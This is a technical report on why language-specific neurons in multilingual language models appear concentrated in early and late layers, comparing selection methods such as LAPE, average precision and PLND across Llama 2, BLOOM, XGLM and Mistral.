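# Why language-specific neurons cluster in the first and last transformer layers

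## What a language-specific neuron is and where it is said to sit

Language-specific neurons are small computing units inside a language model that respond mainly to text in one language or a few. Researchers find them by feeding a model text in several languages and recording which units activate for, say, French but not Japanese. The idea that these neurons gather in the first and last layers, with few in between, goes back to two papers from early 2024, *Language-Specific Neurons* by Tang, Luo and colleagues and *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* by Kojima, Okimura and colleagues. To explain this, researchers soon proposed that a model turns every language into a common representation at the start, works on that, and turns the result back into words at the end. Later studies have found models with a different pattern, and there are competing explanations.

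### One word's path through a model

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 models a prompt with four French words, each followed by its Chinese translation. The prompt ended with the French word "fleur" (flower) and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese should go. The right continuation is the single character 花.

Llama 2 is a decoder model, which means it predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it. These pieces are called tokens, and a fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts the text into them. Llama 2 has 32,000 different tokens, which cover some languages better than others. In one test, Wendler and colleagues used 139 Chinese words, all chosen to be single tokens. Of the 115 Russian words in the same test, only 15 were single tokens. The model can write 花 either as its own token or as three tokens, one for each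 of the bytes (E8, 8A, B1) that encode the character.

Each token picks out one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. The row is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest, and it is the starting value of the hidden state, the vector that carries a token's information from layer to layer. The smallest model has 32 layers and the largest 80. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens (this is how the end of the prompt gets access to "fleur" and to the four worked examples), and a feed-forward block, which processes each position by itself. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state. Writing $h^{(j)}$ for the hidden state after layer $j$:

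$$h^{(j)} = h^{(j-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so an early layer's contribution stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. This affects what one can conclude about the middle layers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a final matrix, the unembedding, which produces a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, with $P(t)$ proportional to $e^{z_t}$. In the example, 花 has the highest probability. The model adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

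### What counts as a neuron, and when it is active

The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward block. In its plain form, which BLOOM (an openly released multilingual model from 2022) uses, the block computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the hidden state as the block receives it. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ is a pattern, and multiplying $x$ by that column gives a number for how strongly the pattern is present. The function $g$ lets large positive numbers through and squashes negative ones to zero or close to it. One number after $g$ is the activation of one neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the output as a sum, $\sum_u n_u w_u$, in which neuron $u$ has an output vector $w_u$ of its own and its activation $n_u$ sets how much of that vector goes into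 the hidden state.

Most recent models use a gated form instead. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these blocks cheaper to run, gives the commonest version, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each hidden unit is now the product of two numbers, a gate value and an "up" value. SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged, dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs, and approaches zero for very negative ones.

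In the plain form, a neuron is "active" when its activation is above zero. For gated models, Tang and colleagues apply the same test to the gate value and ignore the up value. This convention loses information. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a neuron with a large positive gate value can either add its output vector to the hidden state or subtract it, depending on the sign of the up value. A gate value slightly below zero also has an effect, with the sign reversed.

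*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that gate values are above zero about 25% of the time, while the full product is above zero about 50% of the time in every language. Whether the product is positive therefore gives very little information about language. When the same study identified English-specific neurons by comparing the full distributions of their gate values, 63 to 72% of them had a negative average on English text, so a test that only counts how often the gate is positive cannot find those neurons.

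Researchers define "neuron" differently. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons, while Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872. The larger total results from counting every output of every weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward blocks. In this report, "neuron" means one hidden unit of a feed-forward block unless stated otherwise.

### Four ways of looking for language

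A neuron is selective for a language if its activations distinguish that language from others. Selectivity is a statistical property and can mislead. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe a "French" neuron that also fires on French names in non-French text. A language-specific neuron is therefore one that a stated selection method identifies as selective, and a different method may identify different neurons.

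Ablation means switching off chosen neurons and measuring what the model can no longer do. Tang and colleagues set the activations to zero. Others substitute an average value, since zero may lie outside a neuron's normal range. Ferrando and colleagues add that later parts of a model sometimes compensate for the loss, which makes the ablated component look less important than it was.

A neuron can identify a language well even if ablating (removing) it has little effect on the model. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found one neuron whose removal raised the model's prediction error on German text by over 10%. They also tested 229 others that had identified German well at some point in training, and removing most of those did little. The effect also depends on model size. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, removing a single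 neuron raised the error on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, which is a good reason to ablate whole sets of neurons in large models.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. For "fleur", the lens shows the English word "flower" in the middle layers, then 花 near the end. Wendler and colleagues stress that this view is only partial. Much of a middle hidden state points in directions that have almost no effect on token scores, so the lens misses information stored there.

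A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property of the text, such as its language. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new text, the hidden states contain that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

### The claim of 2024

Tang and colleagues call layers near the input "bottom" and layers near the output "top". Kojima and colleagues use "top-1000" and "bottom-1000" for the two ends of a list of neurons ranked by how well their output predicts the language, regardless of layer. To avoid confusion, this report calls layers near the input "early", layers near the output "late", and those in between "middle". The borders are loose and depend on the model's depth, so layer 14 is late in a model with 16 layers but early in one with 80.

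Tang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 and BLOOM and with seven languages. They selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on one or two languages, and concluded that these were "primarily situated in the models' top and bottom layers". Their layer-by-layer analysis is of the 80-layer Llama 2, where the number of these neurons per layer forms a lopsided U from first to last. Switching off the neurons for one language mostly harmed the model's performance in that language, although switching off those for either Chinese or Japanese also harmed the other. With its Simplified Chinese neurons switched off, the model answered a question about climbing Everest in a mix of Traditional characters and English phrases.

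Kojima and colleagues studied eight models from the XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 families, using 500 texts in each of six languages. They excluded the embedding and output matrices because they considered these language-specific by construction. The neurons at both ends of their ranking were mostly in the first and last few layers, while those in the middle of the ranking were mostly in the middle layers. They found this pattern in every language and model size they tested. They suggested a possible explanation in which the middle layers form a language-independent stage.

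Two groups that used different selection methods and different definitions of a neuron found much the same pattern. That is decent evidence about the models they studied, all of which date from 2023 or before, but the pattern doesn't necessarily hold in other models. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language of a model's output, applied Tang and colleagues' method to a 32-layer version of Llama 3.1 and found the neurons mostly in layers 24 to 28. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the neurons at work when a model produces antonyms in several languages. It describes the language-related ones as spread throughout the model, with no single neuron controlling the output language.

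### Three claims that need separating

The 2024 result is still in circulation in its original form, often with more attached to it than anyone counted. *NeuronMoE* (2026), a paper on extending models to new languages, moves within one sentence from the small number of language-specific neurons in middle layers to "abstract, language-agnostic processing" there. At least three different claims are in play:

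- Selective neurons are rare in the middle layers.
- The middle layers contain no information about which language the text is in.
- The middle layers compute in a language-neutral way.

Selective neurons can be rare even in layers that hold a lot of information about which language the text is in. Early layers may write this information into the hidden state, and because each layer adds to that state, the information can pass through the middle layers without any neuron there firing for it. The information may also be spread across many neurons. Ferrando and colleagues note that most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things and that a model can represent one property across many neurons. In that case, the language can be identified from the neurons together even if none of them passes a test for selectivity.

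This seems to happen, at least in one small model. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a probe on each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to tell about 200 languages apart. The probes scored 0.91 in the first layer and 0.88 in the eighth and last, where 1 is perfect. They also compared the same European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French with the average hidden state for each language. In the eighth layer, 98 or 99% of the sentences were closest to their own language's average, although the three versions meant the same thing.

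Martins and Dunn present this as a direct contradiction of earlier work. It contradicts the idea that middle layers contain no information about language, but not the neuron counts, since they did not count neurons. The Llama 3.1 results in *CLaS-Bench* show how the two findings can both be true. Probes identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 on, while the number of selective neurons climbs sharply only from layer 16.

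Language-neutral computation is harder to identify, and counting neurons is a poor test of it. If a model handled every input in the middle layers through something close to English, the neurons involved would fire for all languages, so a selection method would miss them, just as it would if those layers were neutral. The appearance of "flower" between "fleur" and 花 is some evidence for this possibility, although Wendler and colleagues read it as a sign of concepts that lean towards English rather than of translation into English. A successful probe doesn't refute neutrality either, because the model needs information about the output language at the end, and the hidden state could carry it through the middle layers without any of them using it. Martins and Dunn accept that their results are compatible with language-neutral concepts in those layers.

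### Candidate explanations

There are four main possible explanations for the shape of a layer profile. The best known is three-stage processing, in which early layers map each language into a shared representation, middle layers work in it and late layers map it back. The early cluster might instead come from the input, because languages differ in their scripts and tokens and the early layers are the first to process those differences. The late cluster might come from the output vocabulary, since the model must end by scoring one language's tokens above those of all the others. Part of the pattern might also come from the counting method, because the choice of units and the definition of "active" affect which neurons a researcher finds, and so possibly in which layers.

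## How the selection method shapes the layer count

A layer profile shows how many neurons a selection procedure picks in each layer, so its shape depends partly on the procedure. The usual starting points are three methods from 2024. They differ in what they measure, their cutoff and their definition of a neuron, and each choice can add neurons to some layers and remove them from others.

### Entropy of firing rates

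Tang and colleagues call their method language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through the model. For each neuron and each language $k$ they record the activation probability $p^k$, which is the share of tokens on which the neuron is active. They then divide each probability by the sum over all languages, which gives shares $q^k$ that add up to one, and compute the entropy of those shares:

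$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q^k \ln q^k$$

Entropy is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language. With seven languages, it reaches its maximum of $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ nats when a neuron fires equally often in all of them. Low entropy therefore means that a neuron fires mostly in a few languages.

To be selected, a neuron must have low entropy and, in at least one language, an activation probability above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, that threshold is 0.515. The final set is the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, taken from a single list that covers all layers.

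Four invented neurons show how the two rules interact:

| Neuron | Chinese | Japanese | Each of five other languages | Entropy (nats) | Result with a threshold of 0.515 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.03 | passes, counts for Chinese |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1.03 | fails |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 1.04 | passes, counts for Chinese and Japanese |
| D | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.93 | passes, but ranks near the bottom |

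Neuron A's probabilities add up to 0.90, so its shares are 0.667 for Chinese, 0.222 for Japanese and 0.022 for each of the others. Chinese contributes 0.27 to the entropy, Japanese 0.33 and the other five 0.42 together. Whether A is on the final list depends on how many other neurons have lower entropy.

Neuron B prefers Chinese exactly as strongly as neuron A does. Its probabilities are all ten times smaller, but dividing by their sum cancels that factor, so the two neurons have the same entropy. LAPE still discards B because none of its probabilities comes near 0.515. Neuron D fires often enough, on nearly every Chinese token, but it also fires on 60% of the tokens in every other language. Despite its preference for Chinese, this high background rate pushes its entropy almost to the maximum.

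A neuron is selected only if it almost never fires in most languages but fires on more than half of all tokens in at least one. This criterion is narrow. A neuron that detects a single Chinese word is specific to Chinese in the ordinary sense, but it would not be selected because no word makes up half of a Chinese text.

The order of the two rules also matters. Tang and colleagues describe taking the lowest 1% and then applying the threshold, which should leave fewer than 1%, but they report selecting about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons, a full 1%. Applying the threshold first fits these numbers better, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025), a later study that reuses LAPE, explicitly uses that order.

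If so, the threshold excludes most neurons before their entropy is compared. By definition, 5% of all neuron-language pairs lie above the 95th percentile. With seven languages, between 5% of the model's neurons (if each one that passes does so in every language) and 35% (if each passes in only one) are eligible, so at least 65% are excluded. Because the size of the final set is fixed, another neuron, possibly in a different layer, replaces each strongly selective neuron that the threshold removes.

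### How often neurons fire at each depth

The threshold is the same for every layer, so differences in how often neurons fire can affect how many are selected from each layer. These differences are very large in at least one family of models, Meta's OPT, whose activation function sets every negative input to zero. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran over 20 million tokens through OPT models, from sources such as Wikipedia, computer code and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Many neurons in the first half of the network never fired, and in some layers of the largest model more than 70% were dead in this way. The second half had no dead neurons. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often.

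Many of those remaining neurons were token detectors, which fire only for a handful of tokens. The largest model has 5,351 of them, including one in an early layer that responds to "weather", with or without a capital letter or a leading space. If a multilingual model has similar early neurons for French or Japanese words, LAPE's threshold will discard them. This is an inference, since Voita and colleagues did not compare languages, but it suggests that LAPE could undercount an early cluster.

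In two newer models, by contrast, firing rates are roughly U-shaped across the layers. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports how often gate values are above zero in each layer, averaged over seven languages. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this rate is 38% in the first layer, about 17% in the middle of the network and 48% in the last layer. In SmolLM3, a smaller open model with 36 layers, it starts at 46%, falls to 18% in the ninth layer and ends at 45%. A single threshold lets more neurons through where firing rates are high, so it could produce part of a U-shaped profile even if neurons at every depth were equally selective.

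Firing rates alone can't explain the layer counts, though. The first two layers of Llama 3.1 fire more often than any other layer except the last, yet only 45 of the 4,587 neurons LAPE selects are there. A possible reason, seen in neuron D, is that a high firing rate helps a neuron pass the threshold but also raises the entropy if the rate is high in every language. Frequent firing could therefore increase or decrease the number of neurons selected in any given layer.

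The pattern of firing rates also varies between models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined models trained with a penalty that pushes most activations to zero. In these models, the first two layers are the least active, and activity then rises and falls across the first half of the network. Any correction for firing rate would therefore have to be calculated separately for each model.

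The choice of signal also matters. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models with smooth activation functions such as SiLU don't produce exact zeros, so calling a neuron inactive below zero is a convention. The product of the gate and up values is above zero about half the time, regardless of language or depth. In both Llama 3.1 and SmolLM3, the rate is within 0.002 of 0.50 in every layer. When the distribution-aware study selected Llama 3.1 neurons by this product instead of the gate, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in the other languages fell from 22.8 to 4.5.

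### One list for all layers

Because LAPE ranks all neurons together and keeps a fixed number, the count in one layer depends on the other layers. For Llama 3.1, it keeps 4,587 neurons. If the last few layers contained 4,000 neurons with an entropy of 0.3, and each of the other layers had 200 with an entropy of 0.8, only 587 places would remain for those other layers, about 20 each. If the last layers were less selective, the middle layers could have several times as many language-specific neurons without any change in their own behaviour. A low count in the middle layers therefore means that neurons elsewhere rank higher, but the middle layers may still have many selective neurons.

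The 1% share is also a choice. *Language Arithmetics* tries values from 1 to 5%, and Tang and colleagues go up to 10% when they measure how much damage removing French neurons does. A larger share admits neurons with higher entropy, which should raise the count in any layer where many neurons are moderately selective.

Layers with many shared neurons also look fuller than they are if a profile counts those neurons once per language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE treats a neuron as specific to several languages at once if its entropy is low enough, as with neuron C. In the largest Llama 2, the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527 but cover only about 23,000 different neurons. Tang and colleagues report a total of about 7,000 for the second layer. This total appears to count shared neurons more than once,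 because their counts for the seven languages in that layer add up to 6,884.

English also contributes almost nothing to the combined profile, because it has only 836 neurons in that model while every other language has between 4,980 and 6,154. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, avoids this imbalance by selecting the same number of neurons for each language. This makes the languages comparable but doesn't change the ranking across layers.

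### Average precision

Kojima and colleagues treat each unit as a detector for one language and measure how well it works. They average the unit's output over all tokens in each of 3,000 texts, then rank the texts by that average. For each target-language text in the ranking, precision is the share of texts up to and including it that are in the target language. The mean of these shares is the unit's average precision. A perfect detector ranks all 500 target-language texts first and scores 1. A unit unrelated to language scores about 0.17, because 500 of the 3,000 texts are in the target language.

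The 1,000 units with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest all count as language-specific. A low score means that the unit's output is reliably lower in the target language than elsewhere. A unit that ranks all 500 target texts last still scores about 0.09, so the low-scoring units all fall between 0.09 and 0.17, while the high-scoring ones can fall anywhere from 0.17 to 1.

This method has no activity threshold, and multiplying a unit's output by ten doesn't change its score. Neuron B from the table would score fairly well. It fires on 6% of Chinese tokens, so if tokens are treated as independent, it has about an 84% chance of firing at least once in a 30-token Chinese sentence, compared with about 6% in a sentence of the same length in one of the five other languages. A detector for a single rare word would still score badly, because most sentences don't contain the word.

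Kojima and colleagues also count more kinds of units. The smallest XGLM model they tested, with 564 million parameters, has 24 layers and a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. They report 221,184 units in total, which is 9,216 per layer, or nine sets of 1,024. The feed-forward hidden units account for four of the nine sets. The other five match the attention queries, keys and values, the output of the attention block and the output of the feed-forward block. The total for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 works out in the same way, at 42,496 per layer, if the gate and up values are counted separately.

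These additional units could strengthen both clusters. The queries, keys and values in the first layer are only one matrix multiplication away from the embedding matrix, and the output of the last feed-forward block goes directly into the hidden state from which the model predicts the next token. Some of the units at both ends may therefore be close copies of the embedding and output matrices, which Kojima and colleagues deliberately excluded. This is an inference from the architecture, and profiling each kind of unit separately would test it.

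Like LAPE, the method ranks all layers together. It selects 2,000 units per language regardless of model size, which is 0.9% of the units in the smallest XGLM but 0.09% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Comparing the two models' profiles therefore means comparing a broad selection of units with a much narrower one.

### The size of a neuron's effect

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, select neurons by their effect on the layer's output. Their method is parallel language-specific neuron detection, or PLND. For a neuron $N$ in layer $i$ and a text $c$, they define the neuron's importance as

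$$\text{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{i \setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i) \rVert_2$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state that enters the layer, $T_i(h_i)$ is the layer's normal output and $T_{i \setminus N}(h_i)$ is its output with the neuron switched off. A neuron belongs to French if its importance is at least $\epsilon$, a fixed cutoff, for every text in a French corpus. The word "parallel" refers to a shortcut that computes the importance of many neurons at once.

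Switching off a feed-forward neuron removes its activation $n_u$ times its output vector $w_u$, so its importance for a single token is $|n_u| \cdot \lVert w_u \rVert$, the size of the activation times the length of the vector. The sign of the activation makes no difference, so PLND counts negative activations, which LAPE ignores.

PLND's definition does not compare languages, so a neuron that contributes heavily to every text in every language passes the test for each of them. Zhao and colleagues find few such overlaps: about 0.02% of the total neurons are shared by all the languages they tested, compared with roughly 0.13% in the sets they switch off. Even so, PLND measures whether a neuron matters in French, while LAPE measures whether it fires more often in French than in other languages, so there is no reason to expect both methods to give the same profile across layers.

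The fixed cutoff $\epsilon$ probably favours layers with larger output vectors. If every output vector in a layer were twice as long, the importance of every neuron there would double and more neurons would exceed the cutoff, without any change in how they respond to language. This follows from the formula, but we would need to measure each layer's output to know how much it affects real profiles. Dividing a neuron's importance by the length of the layer's whole output would remove the problem.

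Comparisons between attention and feed-forward neurons have a similar problem. For the queries and keys in the attention block, Zhao and colleagues approximate importance by the change in attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. For feed-forward neurons, they use the change in the feed-forward block's output vector. These changes are measured on different scales, so the same $\epsilon$ sets a different standard for each.

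In Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues find fewer language-specific attention neurons in the middle layers but a steady number of language-specific feed-forward neurons across all layers. PLND therefore shows no U-shape for feed-forward neurons, the kind that LAPE counts. Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the middle layers reason in English through attention and use the feed-forward blocks to retrieve knowledge in many languages. The selection method could also explain the steady count, because PLND can select a feed-forward neuron that doesn't prefer any language.

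The paper describes a single cutoff for importance, but the instructions for its released code, in the repository *multilingual analysis*, tell the user to set a number of top neurons for each layer, 1,000 for attention and 2,000 for feed-forward blocks. If the published counts come from these settings, every layer started with the same number of candidates, and only the overlap between texts could make the layers differ. A flat feed-forward profile would then be much less surprising.

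### What a count of positive activations misses

Like LAPE, the distribution-aware method of 2026 uses gate values, but it uses their full range. For each neuron, it builds one histogram of gate values per language and measures how much the histograms overlap, from 0 for no shared area to 1 for identical distributions. It then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between them is as small as possible. The smaller group becomes the neuron's set of languages. The method selects the neuron only if every overlap between the two groups is below a cutoff, about 0.40 in Llama 3.1.

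This method finds four kinds of neurons. The first has positive values only in the target language, and the second has negative values only in the target language. The third has positive values in every language, but they are clearly larger or smaller in one. The fourth has negative values in every language, but they are shifted in one. LAPE is designed for the first kind. A neuron whose values are always positive has an activation probability of 1 in every language and therefore the maximum entropy, so LAPE misses it however much its values differ between languages.

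To compare the two methods, the study replaced the activations of the selected neurons with their average in the other languages. On Wikipedia text in Llama 3.1, replacing the new method's single-language neurons caused 4.9 times as much damage per neuron in the target language as replacing LAPE's. This test suits the new method, which selects neurons whose activations differ greatly between languages, because the test shifts them by that difference. The size of the shift doesn't explain the damage by itself, since shifting random neurons equally far caused only about 1% as much. But the advantage shrinks to about 2.4 times, calculated from the study's figures, when the neurons are set to zero, as Tang and colleagues do.

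Applying both methods to the same models shows how much the choice affects the profile:

| Model | Method | Neurons selected | First quarter of layers | Middle half | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAPE | 4,587 | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distribution-aware, one language | 2,972 | 5% | 14% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distribution-aware, several languages | 654 | 5% | 25% | 70% |
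| SmolLM3 3B | LAPE | 3,962 | 14% | 23% | 64% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Distribution-aware, one language | 2,254 | 13% | 12% | 75% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Distribution-aware, several languages | 530 | 3% | 30% | 67% |

The late cluster appears with every method, but the middle layers' share of single-language neurons varies much more. Including negative activation values roughly halves that share compared with LAPE, so LAPE's exclusion of these values can't explain why so few single-language neurons turn up in the middle layers of these two models.

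The early-layer counts follow a less regular pattern. In SmolLM3's first layer, LAPE finds 44 neurons, while the distribution-aware method finds 131 single-language neurons despite selecting far fewer neurons overall. Neurons in that layer have positive gate values almost half the time, and one would expect LAPE to work less well at such high background rates. Neurons shared by several languages are rare in that layer. They become more common towards the end of the network, and a quarter of those in Llama 3.1 are in its last layer. Including shared neurons in the count therefore changes the measured balance between early and late layers.

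The new method still ranks all layers together, so it has the same problem of competition between layers as LAPE.

### Controls that would separate the method from the model

Ranking neurons within each layer would remove the competition between layers. Taking the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in every layer selects the same number from each, so the number to report is the entropy cutoff for each layer's 1%. If the cutoff were 0.5 nats in the first and last layers and 1.5 in the middle, the selected neurons in the middle layers would be clearly less selective. If it were 0.5 at the ends and 0.6 in the middle, a pooled ranking would be turning a small difference in selectivity into a large difference in neuron counts.

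Varying the activity threshold would show how much a layer profile depends on firing rates. Researchers could lower the threshold step by step from 0.515, or compute the 95th percentile within each layer instead of across the whole model. If the early cluster grew under a lower threshold, that would suggest it contains neurons like B, which respond to one language but don't fire often. Researchers who have saved the activation probabilities can run both this check and the ranking within layers without running the model again.

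Shuffling the language labels is most useful for average precision. If the 3,000 texts are randomly assigned to six made-up languages, the method still selects 2,000 units for each, because it has no minimum score. Those units should score close to 0.17, and the difference between real and shuffled scores in each layer would show how well the units there distinguish languages. Shuffling documents would reveal less for LAPE, because with 100 million tokens per language, random differences mostly average out and nearly all entropies would be close to the maximum. Replacing languages with topics or genres would be a harder test. If neurons specific to legal or medical text also clustered in the first and last layers, the U-shape would need an explanation unrelated to language.

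Applying the selection method to an untrained model with the same architecture and tokenizer would give a baseline for the layer counts. The model's weights are random, but French and Japanese text consist of different tokens, so some neurons will respond more often to one language than to the other by chance. If these neurons are concentrated in particular layers, that concentration must come from the tokens, the architecture or the selection method. Their distribution across layers could then be compared with that of the trained model.

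## Which layers hold the neurons, model by model

Tang and colleagues give the most detailed layer counts. Their appendix lists the language-specific neurons in every layer of four models: Llama 2 in three sizes (7B, 13B and 70B, where B stands for billions of parameters) and BLOOM 7B. The main text discusses layers only for Llama 2 70B. It reports only ablation results for Mistral, OPT and Phi-2, so the paper has no layer profile for Mistral.

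### Llama 2 and BLOOM under LAPE

The table below adds up the published counts over all languages, seven for Llama 2 and six for BLOOM, so neurons shared between languages are included more than once. "The last tenth" means the last three layers in Llama 2 7B and BLOOM, the last four in Llama 2 13B and the last eight in Llama 2 70B.

| Model | Layers | Total count | First two layers | Rest of the first half | Second half before the last tenth | Last tenth |
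|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 5,024 | 26% | 9% | 52% | 13% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 8,238 | 27% | 14% | 45% | 14% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 34,527 | 22% | 11% | 39% | 27% |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | 6,070 | 0% | under 1% | 27% | 73% |

The early cluster in Llama 2 is very narrow, spanning mostly one or two layers. The 7B model has 1,144 language-specific neurons in the first layer, 160 in the second, 7 in the third and none in the fourth. The 13B model has 1,236 in the first layer, 1,027 in the second and 9 in the third. The 70B model has 795 in the first layer, 6,884 in the second, 26 in the third and 543 in the fourth.

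Double counting could inflate this spike a lot. The largest count for a single language in the second layer of the 70B model is 1,589, for Vietnamese, so the number of different neurons there must lie between 1,589 and 6,884. Even the minimum is far above the counts in layers 5 to 47, which average about 100 each, so the early cluster in this model would remain after any correction for neurons shared between languages. Its size relative to the late cluster is much less certain.

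The late cluster is wider and has a more complicated shape. In Llama 2 7B, the counts climb slowly from about layer 13, peak at 316 in layer 27 and end at 220 in the last layer. In the 70B model, they jump from 110 in layer 47 to over 400 in layer 48 and reach about 760 in layer 60. They then fall by half before climbing to more than 1,800 in each of the last two layers.

Different languages produce the two late peaks in the 70B model. Layer 60 has 190 French, 208 Spanish and 163 Indonesian neurons, but 59 Chinese and 54 Japanese. In the last layer, Chinese has 484 and Japanese 438, about twice as many as each of the other three. The 7B model has the same split. In layer 27, French has 86 neurons and Japanese 7, while in the last layer French has 32 and Japanese 50. A total across all languages therefore combines at least two distributions, and a different choice of languages would move the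 peak.

BLOOM doesn't fit the paper's main conclusion. It has no language-specific neurons in its first four layers and only 27 in its first half. The last five layers hold 5,428 of the 6,070 total, or 89%. Indonesian accounts for 2,823 of the total, but without it the last five layers still hold 85%, so the pattern isn't due to one language.

So the paper that introduced LAPE already contained a clear exception to its own conclusion. *Language Arithmetics* describes this exception inconsistently. Its introduction groups BLOOM with Llama 2 as models that differ from newer ones, but its discussion correctly says that BLOOM's language-specific neurons are concentrated only in the late layers.

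### XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 under average precision

Kojima and colleagues also tested BLOOM, in three smaller sizes (560 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters), and for most languages they did find an early cluster. To describe the shape of each layer profile, they fitted a beta distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters:

$$f(x) \propto x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$$

Here $x$ is the depth in the network, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the curve rises towards the first layer, and if it is above 1, the curve falls to zero there. The parameter $\beta$ has the same effect at the last layer. The curve is therefore U-shaped only if both are below 1. The highest-scoring French units in BLOOM 1.7B meet this condition, with $\alpha = 0.61$ and $\beta = 0.47$. The corresponding Spanish units in Llama 2 7B have $\alpha = 1.76$ and $\beta = 0.58$,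 so their curve rises only towards the last layer.

The full set covers eight models, six languages and both ends of the ranking, or 96 curves. In all 96, $\beta$ is below 1, so the late cluster has no exceptions. In 13 of them, $\alpha$ is above 1:

- Six are for German in BLOOM, which covers all three sizes and both ends of the ranking.
- Four are for French and Spanish in Llama 2 7B.
- Two are for Spanish in Llama 2 13B.
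- One is for the high-scoring German units in Llama 2 7B.

The paper's summary that the pattern stays the same across languages and models is thus right for the late cluster but only mostly right for the early one. The test is also lenient, since the high-scoring English units in Llama 2 7B pass with an $\alpha$ of 0.91, which describes a curve that is almost flat over the first layers.

The German exception is hard to explain by training data alone. BLOOM's developers did not deliberately include either German or Japanese, yet Japanese has an early cluster in all three sizes.

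The two papers' results differ for Llama 2 7B and BLOOM. In Llama 2 7B, LAPE identifies 220 French neurons in the first layer, more than in any other layer, while the fitted curve for average precision shows no early cluster for French. This may be partly because a smooth curve can miss a spike that is one layer wide. In BLOOM, average precision shows early clusters, but LAPE shows none.

Size could explain the BLOOM result, because the two groups tested different sizes of the model. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, $\alpha$ for the high-scoring French units rises from 0.56 in the smallest BLOOM to 0.83 in the largest, and for the high-scoring Spanish units it rises from 0.52 to 0.95. If that trend continued, the early cluster for these languages would be gone at 7B. But $\alpha$ for English stays at about 0.55 in all three sizes, and the low-scoring French units show no such rise.

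The early cluster could also come from the attention units that Kojima and colleagues count in addition to feed-forward neurons. Applying average precision to only the feed-forward neurons of BLOOM 3B would help settle this. If the early cluster disappeared, the attention units would account for it.

### Mistral, where attention and feed-forward differ

Zhao and colleagues published only one layer profile, for the version of Mistral 7B that its developers tuned to follow instructions. It shows how many language-specific neurons are active in each layer, averaged over queries, where a neuron is one row or column of a weight matrix. The count dips in the middle layers for attention and stays level across layers for feed-forward.

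Later papers often cite this result as if it showed another U-shape. *Language Arithmetics* lists it with the other two papers from 2024 as evidence for specialisation in both early and late layers. That reading is fair for attention but wrong for feed-forward neurons.

Zhao and colleagues divide Mistral into an early, a middle and a late stage. They tried several borders between the stages and chose the ones for which switching off the neurons hurt Chinese reading comprehension most and English least. They did not base the borders on neuron counts. This method gave six early layers and three late ones for Mistral, and eight early and two late for Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama 2.

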